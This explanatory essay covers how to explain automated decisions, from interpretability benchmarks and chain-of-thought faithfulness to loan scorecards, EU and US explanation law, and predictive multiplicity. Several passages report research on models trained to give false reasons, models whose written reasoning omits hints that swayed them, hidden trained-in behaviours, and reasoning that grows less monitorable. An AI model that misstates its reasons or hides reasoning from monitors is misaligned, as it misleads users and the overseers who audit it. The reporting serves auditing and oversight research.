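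Partial readings can still be useful. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had hidden in a model through further training, a task that does not require explaining everything else the model does.

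### Testing the methods on known rules

With an ordinary network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, solved this problem by training language models to follow rules the researchers chose. Each model received ten facts about a case, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of them. The researchers made 720 such models from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and kept only those that followed their rule in more than 95 percent of test cases.

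The researchers also controlled what the models wrote about their own decisions. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer, such as "because oversight = Low". Another third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the results of one interpretability method. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second AI system used that rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. Since the rules gave a yes about half the time, guessing would be about 50 percent accurate. The table gives the average accuracy, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

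| Information besides the ten decisions | Model trained only to answer | Trained to give true reasons | Trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

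The models' own explanations were the most useful information when the reasons they gave were true, but slightly worse than no explanation when the reasons were false. Relevance patching, a modified form of the gradient method, helped in every case, by about four to six points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Relevance patching helped the AI system name the right facts. For models trained only to answer, the system scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 without any tool, on a scale that penalises both missing and wrongly named facts. Much of this advantage disappeared when the system predicted the models' decisions, because knowing that horsepower matters doesn't reveal the cut-off. For rules with four facts, the system predicted only 57 to 61 percent of decisions correctly, whichever method it used.

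Zhong and colleagues also examined why some methods failed. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, in addition to what the fact's identity and value explained. Scores from the logit lens, a method that translates a network's intermediate signals into likely words, depended mostly on which fact was being scored and hardly at all on whether the model used it. A method like this can show that the network represents an applicant's age, which is easy to mistake for evidence that age affected the decision.

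The study also tested a simple program that made predictions without using the models' internals. It searched for decision trees that agreed with the ten known decisions and took a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1 percent for models trained only to answer and 78.5 percent for those with false reasons, almost as good as relevance patching. Knowing that the rule is a small decision tree therefore helped about as much as the best internal evidence, but auditors of real models rarely know the form of the rule.

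Circuit tracing may work better on larger models and other tasks than these results suggest. The models were small, and the researchers added the rules through a light form of further training. They used existing sparse autoencoders and tracing tools for Gemma, which may have missed whatever the extra training changed. But the rules were far simpler than most of what an auditor would look for, so the failure is worrying. When Zhong and colleagues let an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching, it tested 78 variants and gained only one or two points.

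### Can a model explain itself?

Chatbots often write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text is an easy way to look for the reasons behind a decision, but the text is itself an output and may leave out something the model used. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

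Models trained to reason at length are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but still not reliable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

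Both models are old by now, and the problem seems to be changing as models get more capable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it is less useful to someone watching for problems. If a model can do more of its reasoning internally, a reader has less reason to assume that the written steps are complete, though neither finding shows that those steps are false.

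Researchers are therefore trying to detect reasoning that models don't write down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They used it to uncover reasoning that didn't appear in the output. The technique reaches only some of a model's processing because, by their account, much more of it is automatic and the model can't report it.

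A user without such tools can still test a model's written explanation. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is her late payments, the lender can remove them from the application and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the late payments weren't necessary for the refusal, although they might have been one of two sufficient reasons, as in the OR rule. The lender can also change facts that the explanation didn't mention. In Pando, these tests would expose a false explanation fairly quickly, because the cited facts never affected the answer.

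### Choosing a method for one decision

These methods differ in what they show, which decisions they work for and how someone can check them:

| Method | What it shows | Where it works | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Rough effects of features near one case | Any model one can run | Predict the model's output for other nearby cases |
| Shapley values | Each feature's share of the difference from a baseline | Any model one can run | Run the model with the features changed |
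| Gradients, relevance patching | Which features affect the output | Models with open weights | Test on models with known rules |
| Circuit tracing | Some of the steps between input and output | About a quarter of prompts tried | Suppress a unit and compare the effects |
| Sparse training | Nearly all the steps of a simple task | Small, specially trained models | Remove everything outside the circuit |
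| Neuron descriptions | What one part does across many inputs | Open models so far | Predict when the neuron fires, or switch it off |
| Written reasoning | A reason in ordinary language | Models that write text | Change the facts it cites |

None of them makes a large network as readable as a scorecard. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how networks produce their outputs. Lindsey writes that the team has now largely turned to more immediate problems, such as detecting misbehaviour that goes unmentioned in a model's output and finding the causes of particular incidents.

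Combining two methods can give a fairly clear explanation of a single loan decision. The lender could use relevance patching to pick the three features that seem to matter most, then run the model on all eight combinations of the applicant's values and the baseline's for those features, keeping her other features unchanged. This would show whether late payments and debt combine like AND, like OR, or as separate effects that add up. The eight outputs would come directly from the model, without approximation. But they would hold only for this applicant and these values, and if relevance patching had missed an important feature, the lender might never test it.

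## If the whole model can be read, what about one decision stays open?

Someone who tests a black box can always wonder whether the test missed something. A short formula or a small tree can be read in full, yet TechTarget's guide warns that even then it is often impossible to be certain why the model made a decision. The guide gives no argument for this. The logistic loan model is a good test of the claim because the whole model fits on one line.

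### The calculation is certain

The applicant has a debt ratio of 40 percent, two late payments and five years in her job. From these, the model calculates log-odds of default of −0.3, or a risk of about 43 percent. The lender refuses her because its cut-off is 40 percent, or log-odds of about −0.405. Anyone can repeat the sum and get the same answer, so, as with the toy lender, there is no doubt about what the model computed.

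This certainty depends on having the same weights, three input values and cut-off that the lender's model used that day. The exact weights matter because rounding them to whole numbers would have got her approved. A lender that keeps decent records can check all of this.

An applicant who asks why she was turned down usually wants a reason, such as "your debts are too high", rather than the whole calculation. Giving a reason means choosing part of the calculation, and the model's formula doesn't determine which part to choose.

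### Compared with whom?

Every contribution is a difference from some baseline. The table shows hers for three of them, with invented averages for the last two:

| Baseline | Debt ratio | Late payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every feature | +2.0 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Average applicant (30%, 0.5 late payments, 6 years) | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Average of those who only just passed (30%, 2 late payments, 2 years) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

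All three rows are correct. In each, the contributions add up to the difference between the baseline's log-odds (−3.0, −1.8 and −0.5) and her −0.3. Her debt counts most when the baseline is zero, but her late payments count most when it is the average applicant. Her late payments don't count at all when she is compared with people who only just passed, because those people had two as well. The contribution of her years in the job changes sign, because five years is a good record next to someone who started today but slightly short next to the average applicant.

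Zero seems the natural baseline only because of how the formula is written. The lender could instead record how many years short of ten an applicant has been in the job, and start the sum at −4.0 rather than −3.0. Every applicant's prediction would stay the same, but her five years in the job would now add 0.5 to her log-odds instead of subtracting 0.5.

A sensible baseline depends on what she is asking. If she wants to know why she looks riskier than most people, the average applicant is the right comparison. If she wants to know why she narrowly failed, people who narrowly passed are better. If she wants to know why her neighbour got a loan and she didn't, the neighbour is the baseline. Choosing a baseline completes the question, and the contributions are then as certain as the sum itself, without any new facts about the model.

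### What would have changed the decision?

A contrastive explanation avoids baselines by describing what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Our applicant needs to lower her log-odds by slightly more than 0.105. With everything else unchanged, any one of these would do it:

- a debt ratio about 2.1 percentage points lower
- one late payment fewer
- about 1.1 more years in her job

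The formula doesn't single out any of them as *the* reason, but they differ a lot in practice. If she earns $4,000 a month, she could get below the cut-off by cutting her monthly repayments by $85. She can't undo a late payment, and she would have to wait about 13 months for the extra time in her job. Small changes also add up, so one point less debt and seven more months in her job would together be enough.

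The order here need not match the order of the contributions. Compared with the average applicant, her late payments count most, but her debt is probably the easiest thing to change. A feature can also count against someone even if changing it would not reverse the refusal. Her job history adds 0.1 compared with the average, but if she had the average six years, her risk would be 40.1 percent and the lender would still refuse her.

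It can also be hard to keep everything else unchanged. A better-paid job would lower her debt ratio, but it would also reset her years in the job to zero. She would then need a ratio below about 27.9 percent instead of 37.9 percent, which would take a pay rise of more than 43 percent if she paid off no debt. An applicant who was told only to reduce her debt ratio by 2.1 points might change jobs and be refused again.

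### Reasons that are enough on their own

Another way to give a reason is to name facts that guarantee the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, set out the standard definitions. Let $\kappa$ be the classifier, $v$ the case in question, $c$ the decision about it and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all possible cases. A set of features $X$ is sufficient if

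$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In words, every possible case that matches this one on the features in $X$ gets the same decision, whatever its other features are. The set $X$ is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature from it makes this false.

A set of features $Y$ is contrastive if changing only those features can change the decision:

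$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Again, the set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do.

Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, we could reverse the original decision by changing the contrastive set, without touching the features that were supposed to guarantee that decision. We can therefore work out all the minimal sufficient reasons from the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa.

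Each of the loan applicant's three features is a contrastive explanation by itself, so a sufficient reason for her refusal has to include all three and is no shorter than her entire application. This is typical of people close to a cut-off. Someone with a terrible record may have a very short sufficient reason, like the toy lender's applicant whose nine late payments were enough to guarantee refusal.

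Other decisions have too many sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of three warning flags: a missed payment, high debt and a new job. An applicant has all three. Any two flags are enough for a refusal, so each of the three possible pairs is a minimal sufficient reason, and no flag appears in all three pairs.

People often test a cause by asking whether the result would have been the same without it. That test fails here because the refusal was what philosophers call overdetermined. The lender would still have refused her without any one of the three flags, which were the missed payment, the high debt and the new job. By this test, none of them seems to have mattered, though together they are why she didn't get the loan.

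This makes refusal letters hard to write. A letter that names the missed payment and the high debt is true, and those two flags are enough for a refusal. But if the applicant clears the missed payment and applies again, the lender will refuse her because of the other two flags. A letter that lists all three includes one that wasn't needed for the refusal. The best letter would probably explain that two flags are enough for a refusal, and that she had three and has to clear two of them to be approved.

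### Tests that made no difference

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows that it is often a mistake to treat the tests along an input's path through a decision tree as the reason for the decision.

Their simplest example is the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$". A lender, for instance, might refuse anyone who has missed a payment this year ($x_1$ = 1) or has a court judgment against them ($x_2$ = 1). Its decision tree tests $x_1$ first, and tests $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is 0. For an applicant with a court judgment but no missed payments, the case (0,1), the path through the tree includes both facts. But the judgment alone guarantees the refusal, so her payment record is irrelevant, and it would be absurd to tell her that the lender refused her partly because she hadn't missed a payment.

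Testing for the judgment first would fix her explanation but cause the same problem for somebody with a missed payment and no judgment. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues prove that no tree can avoid this problem for rules of this form. If a tree correctly says whether a case has at least one of $m$ warning signs, one of its paths must contain $m$ tests even though a single sign is enough to settle the answer. With ten warning signs, somebody's path will have nine irrelevant noes and one yes.

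The 2020 study measured how common this is by training trees on public data sets with two programs. One of them, from the company Interpretable AI, is meant to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to six levels. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in these trees contained at least one irrelevant test, and those paths covered 20.1 percent of all possible cases. For the other program, ITI, the figures were 46.9 and 37.7 percent. On average, then, most possible cases got a path without irrelevant tests, but the trees varied widely. In one that rated cars, 86 percent of the paths had irrelevant tests, and they covered 89 percent of the possible cases.

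Trees optimised to be as small as possible also contain irrelevant tests. The 2022 paper examined several published by other researchers and found such tests in 55 to 75 percent of their paths. One of these trees uses the centre and four corners of the board to predict whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses. If X has the centre, the tree predicts a win. Otherwise, its tests amount to checking whether X has two corners on the same side of the board.

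Suppose X has only the two right-hand corners. The path tests all five squares, although those two corners are enough for the prediction. If X has all four corners but not the centre, the path tests the centre, the top left and the bottom left, and then predicts a win. This suggests that X's left-hand corners are the reason, but the right-hand corners are also sufficient, and the path tests neither of them. Izza and colleagues list the left and right sides as sufficient reasons for this board. The top and bottom sides are sufficient too, and only the order of the tests determines which of the four the path shows. To change the prediction, someone would have to remove X from both ends of a diagonal.

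Irrelevant tests are at least easy to remove. A program drops one test from the path and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different decision. If it couldn't, the program leaves the test out and moves on to the next one. For Interpretable AI's trees, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. But when a path contains more than one sufficient reason, the order in which the program drops tests can determine which reason is left.

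A minimal reason can also be too specific. One tree in the 2022 paper predicts reoffending. Its explanation for a 25-year-old with two prior offences could be that he is 25 and has two prior offences. This is sufficient, but it sounds as though a 24-year-old might have been treated differently. Izza and colleagues point out that being 25 or under with two or more prior offences would also be sufficient, and he would learn far more about the model from that reason.

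The paper concludes that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition, because a path with a wasted test is still a true record of what the tree did, and anyone who can see a small tree can notice that both branches of a test lead to the same decision. Sufficient reasons must also hold whatever the other features are, which includes combinations that never occur, and a test may seem necessary only because of them. Shapley values share this problem. The 2022 method lets users rule out such combinations, but somebody has to list them. Trees can still be readable, but the results show that the route to a decision can differ from the reason for it, even in this textbook example of a readable model.

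### Facts that aren't in the model

Once someone has said exactly what they want to know, a reader can work out baselines, contrasts and sufficient reasons from the formula or the tree, but can't learn other things about a decision by reading the model.

Even when the whole model can be read, it may be unclear what a feature stands for. The loan model uses years in the current job and doesn't use age. But suppose applicants under 30 have spent two years in their jobs on average and older applicants ten. With a weight of −0.1 per year, the job feature then gives the younger group log-odds 0.8 higher on average. If the lender refuses a 26-year-old, in one sense her age clearly wasn't the reason, because it wasn't an input. But the feature may have received its weight in training mainly because it separates young borrowers from old ones, and in that case age is a large part of the explanation.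 The weight alone doesn't show whether this happened. Finding out would take data on the borrowers' ages, and perhaps a comparison with a model trained without the job feature.

Reading the model also can't show whether its inputs were true. Suppose one of our applicant's late payments really belongs to someone with a similar name. With the right record, her log-odds would be −0.9 and her risk about 29 percent, so the lender would approve her. "Two late payments" is an accurate report of what the model used, but the best explanation of her refusal is a clerical error. She is probably the only person who could spot it, and only if the lender tells her which facts it used.

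People also make decisions that the formula doesn't explain. It doesn't show who chose the 40 percent cut-off, or whether they chose it because of expected losses or because the bank was short of money to lend that month. A loan officer might also be allowed to overrule the score. If he refuses someone whom the model would approve, even a complete explanation of the score won't explain the refusal. If he refuses an applicant whom the model also rejects, it may be unclear whether he relied on the score or would have refused her anyway.

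Mittelstadt describes six types of explanation for AI systems, set out by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. They cover the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data it used and how, and the steps taken on fairness, on safety and performance, and on the system's effects on society. An applicant can learn most of the rationale and part of the data explanation from a readable model, but needs documents and people for the rest.

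So TechTarget's warning is right about more than it first seems, but the difficulty isn't a residue of mystery inside simple models. Sometimes the question is incomplete and has several certain answers. Sometimes the answer depends on records, borrowers or staff, and then it may well be uncertain. (The model could also have come out differently in training, which is a separate problem.)

### What the law accepts as a reason

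In many places, the law requires lenders to give a reason for their decisions, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what a reason is. European and American rules handle that question differently.

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog's commentary on the case, her credit score was good, so the score alone would hardly have explained the refusal to her. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it, and another then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company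 had to do in practice.

The Court ruled in case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. Sending only an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible. Our lender therefore couldn't satisfy the Court by sending its applicant the formula, even though the formula describes the calculation completely.

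The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This contrastive explanation would suit our applicant well, because she would learn that 2.1 points less debt would have been enough. It would work less well for the woman with three flags if the company varied one fact at a time, since she would hear that nothing made a difference. The press release presents this kind of explanation as optional, so companies still have some choice.

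Companies have less room to withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret. A company that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see. National laws can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses the system to make the decision, such as a bank that bought its model from someone else. The right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear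 and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". If a loan officer can overrule the score, for example, the applicant can ask how much the score mattered. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR may often take precedence.

It is not entirely clear when the right begins. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and Article 86 appears to fall under it. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the EU blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.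 The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, while a refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already protects her. Until a court or the Commission settles this, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

Neither text specifies what the "main elements" are when a lender gets different answers from different baselines. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the EU to fill such gaps. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and actionable, and connect them to ways of enforcing the right and getting redress.

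American rules are more specific about choosing reasons. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or tells her she has a right to them. Regulation B requires the reasons to be the specific, principal ones. The official commentary on the regulation has long described two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to find these reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for everyone who applied.

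These are the last two baselines in the table of contributions. If our lender used the first method, the applicant's notice would list her debt ratio as the main reason and omit her late payments. With the second, her late payments would come first. Both notices would be accurate about the model, and the commentary allows both methods, as well as others that give similar results. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can write just "length of employment", without saying whether it was too short. The European Court's standard is stricter here, since an applicant who reads only those three words doesn't know how the lender used her data.

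## Could an equally good model have decided the case differently?

Our loan applicant's 43 percent risk comes from one set of weights. If training had given each late payment a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, her risk would have been 38 percent and the lender would have approved her. The lender would need the past borrowers' records to check whether that model would have been as accurate, because the formula alone doesn't show which other formulas would have fitted the data equally well.

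Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. He worried that when such models imply different accounts of how the outcomes arise, researchers have little reason to believe the account implied by the model they happened to fit. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that lenders and courts have a further problem, because equally accurate models can also give the same person different decisions. The paper calls this predictive multiplicity.

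### Counting the cases that could go either way

To measure predictive multiplicity, a developer starts with a baseline model $h_0$, usually the most accurate of its type. The Rashomon set contains every model of that type whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the baseline's:

$$R_\epsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h_0) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the type of model, such as all linear models, and $L$ is the error rate on the training cases. Marx and colleagues usually allow a small tolerance because a model that does slightly worse in training may do better on new cases. Which models count as equally good therefore depends on the developer's choices. A lender that considers only scorecards with five features will find fewer rivals than one that considers all linear models.

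Marx and colleagues define two measures over this set:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in R_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)] \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in R_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one model in the set decides differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender replaced the baseline with a single other model from the set. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, because it can count a different model for each case.

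Their example has 100 cases at four corner points. We can treat these as borrowers with or without high debt and late payments, 25 in each group. Everyone with exactly one problem defaulted, and everyone else repaid. The table shows what four linear classifiers would do:

| Borrower's problems | Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** |
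| Late payments only | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | **Approve** | Refuse |
| High debt only | Defaulted | Refuse | **Approve** | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both | Repaid | **Refuse** | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The mistakes are in bold. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, so these four classifiers, each 75 percent accurate, are the best available. Since each is wrong about a different group, any two of them disagree about two groups, or 50 borrowers, and the discrepancy is 50 percent. But every group has at least one classifier that would approve it and one that would refuse it, so the ambiguity is 100 percent, and every decision depends on which classifier the lender picked.

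Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most $2L(h_0) + \epsilon$. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong. The baseline is wrong in a share $L(h_0)$ of cases and the rival in at most $L(h_0) + \epsilon$, so the share of cases where they disagree can't exceed the sum of these error rates. In the example, the limit is 2 × 25 + 0 = 50 percent, which equals the discrepancy we found. With a 2 percent error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit would be 5 percent.

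Equally good models can therefore disagree most when outcomes are hard to predict. Readable models often do about as well as black boxes on these noisy problems. A lender that can use a simple scorecard without losing accuracy may well have many other equally accurate scorecards to choose from.

Comparing only yes-or-no decisions can miss some of the disagreement between models. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an artificial example in which two models of nearly equal quality make the same yes-or-no prediction for everyone, yet one estimates a certain person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40 percent. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the models would lead to different decisions about that person. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest calculating a "viable prediction range" for each person, from the lowest to the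 highest risk that any model in the set would give. In their experiments, conflicts were more common for unusual cases near the boundary between the classes, and for minority groups.

### Two studies of reoffending

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on the Broward County data that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. They considered all linear models that used 18 yes-or-no features. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that would reverse the prediction. If that model's error rate was within the tolerance, they counted the prediction as ambiguous.

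The best model was wrong about a third of the time. Switching to another model at most one percentage point less accurate could have changed 17 percent of the predictions, and 44 percent of people had a prediction that depended on which of these models was used. Across eight data sets about reoffending or missing court dates, that share ranged from 4 to 53 percent. For violent reoffending, the choice of model affected the predictions for 72.9 percent of African-American defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants.

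The best model predicted that one person would reoffend, but the researchers found a rival model that predicted the opposite. The two models had the same error rates, to a tenth of a percentage point, on both the training data and held-back cases, and their predictions matched for almost everyone else. But the best model gave a weight of 0.5 to being 25 or younger, while the rival gave it 10.3. Both models are readable, but someone who read only one of them would not learn how fragile the prediction was.

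The results from Catalonia's prisons look much milder. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each, to build alternatives to the RisCanvi score. They fitted whole-number scorecards with SLIM and required that no adverse fact lower a score. Among cards of nearly the same accuracy, they then searched for those with similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups. With a tolerance of one percentage point, they found 78 cards, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

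Two cards picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time. All 78 cards agreed about nearly 70 percent of people, and the disagreements mostly concerned people close to the cut-off. To see how good this is, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest possible average agreement for $K$ models:

$$\text{agreement} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - r(1-r)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and $r$ is the part of $\mu$ after the decimal point. Agreement is lowest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over the cases, as the four classifiers in the table do. With $K = 4$ and $\mu = 1$, the formula gives 1 − 3/6 = 50 percent, which is how often any two of them agree. If 78 cards were each wrong about 35 percent of people, roughly the error rate of the ordinary SLIM cards in the test, the guaranteed agreement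 would be only about 54 percent. The Catalan cards agreed far more often because they mostly made the same mistakes.

The 91 percent and the 44 percent measure different things, so they don't show that the problem is smaller in Catalonia than in Florida. The Catalan figure closest to ambiguity is the roughly 30 percent of people for whom the cards did not all give the same result. That figure comes from the 78 cards the search happened to return, whereas Marx and colleagues searched for a rival model for each person. A similar search in Catalonia could raise the 30 percent but not lower it.

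The difference between the two kinds of search can be large. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings on the Florida data, they found an ambiguity of 10 percent instead of 44 percent. Singh and Castillo leave the person-by-person search for future work. Their study is good evidence that two sensible scorecards will usually agree, but there could still be an equally good card that does not flag a prisoner whom all 78 cards flag.

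### The same decision for different reasons

Although the Catalan cards usually agreed, the points they gave for each feature varied widely. Two models can reach the same decision about someone for quite different reasons, as with correlated features that share a weight in different ways. Suppose our lender could have used a rival model that is just as accurate:

| | Lender's model | Rival model |
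|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Debt ratio of 40% | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Two late payments | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Five years in job | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds of default | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Cut in debt ratio needed for approval | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |

Both models put the applicant's risk at 43 percent, but when contributions are measured from zero, her debt counts most in the lender's model and her late payments count most in the rival. If she cut her debt ratio to 37.5 percent, the lender would approve her under its current model. But if the lender had switched to the rival by the time she reapplied, her risk would be 40.7 percent and the lender would refuse her again, even though she had done what the first explanation implied.

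In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues looked for such differences in neural networks. They trained groups of 100 networks on each of five data sets. The networks within a group differed only in their random starting weights, only in the order of the training cases, or only in which neurons the training method randomly switched off. Whenever two of the more accurate networks gave the same answer, they compared the features that post-hoc explanations ranked as most relevant.

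On the tabular data sets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features. They also disagreed more about the answers, even though fewer of them came close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

This is only indirect evidence that the networks had different reasons. All four explanation methods in the study are post-hoc, and Apicella and colleagues warn that different explanations don't prove that the networks work differently inside. Scorecards avoid this problem because their points are the actual computation. The varying points on the Catalan cards are therefore more direct evidence that models can make the same decisions for different reasons.

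### What to do about contested cases

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the cards would give. In yes-or-no terms, one favourable card is enough. They base this on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. The table compares the rule with ordinary SLIM cards on the people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent reoffended:

| | Single SLIM card | Lowest-risk rule |
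|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who didn't reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Among the 1,881 people, the rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer and miss about 80 more who went on to reoffend. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from correcting a general overestimate of risk. The training data left out people released between 2015 and 2018 who hadn't reoffended, because their five-year follow-up wasn't over. Singh and Castillo compared the rule with averaging, random choice and a highest-risk rule. A single card with a higher cut-off would be another natural comparison, since it might give similar results and would be simpler to read.

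Under the lowest-risk rule, each prisoner's score still comes from one readable card. But two prisoners' scores may come from different cards, and understanding the whole system may mean reading all 78. The rule makes most sense when a wrong prediction mainly hurts the person it is about. A lender that used it would lose money on the extra defaults.

Averaging models can make the result harder to interpret, depending on what the developer averages. Averaging the log-odds from the two loan models above gives another linear model, with weights of 0.04 for debt and 0.8 for late payments. A lender can read it as easily as either original, though the average of many short scorecards may use a long list of features. A developer can average additive models curve by curve in the same way. But a majority vote among models generally has no such simple form, and even two linear models can be hard to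 explain when combined.

Averaging also leaves some arbitrariness. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out that two small groups of models drawn from the same Rashomon set can still give different answers near the cut-off. Averaging doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) trained 25 good models of several types on each of four data sets. The best single model was more accurate than the average on three of them.

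**Randomising** means picking a model at random for each case, so that an applicant on whom the models disagree won't get the same refusal every time she applies. In the tests by Haghighat and colleagues, random choice lowered accuracy by about 1 to 4 percent compared with averaging. Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike it. It also makes individual decisions harder to explain, because a full explanation of a refusal would have to include both the formula the lender used and the fact that it was picked at random.

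**Abstaining** means leaving contested cases to a person. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that if the lender refers every case on which any good model disagrees with the baseline, the share it refers equals the ambiguity. On the Florida data, a person would have to decide 44 percent of cases. The model stays readable for the rest, but applicants whose cases are referred must rely on the reviewer to explain the decision.

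Banerjee and colleagues refer cases more selectively, based on how close the models' combined prediction is to the cut-off and how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. In tests with language models, this missed fewer wrong predictions than auditing a single model did, and referred moderately more cases. But the models can all agree and still be wrong, so some mistakes will never reach a reviewer.

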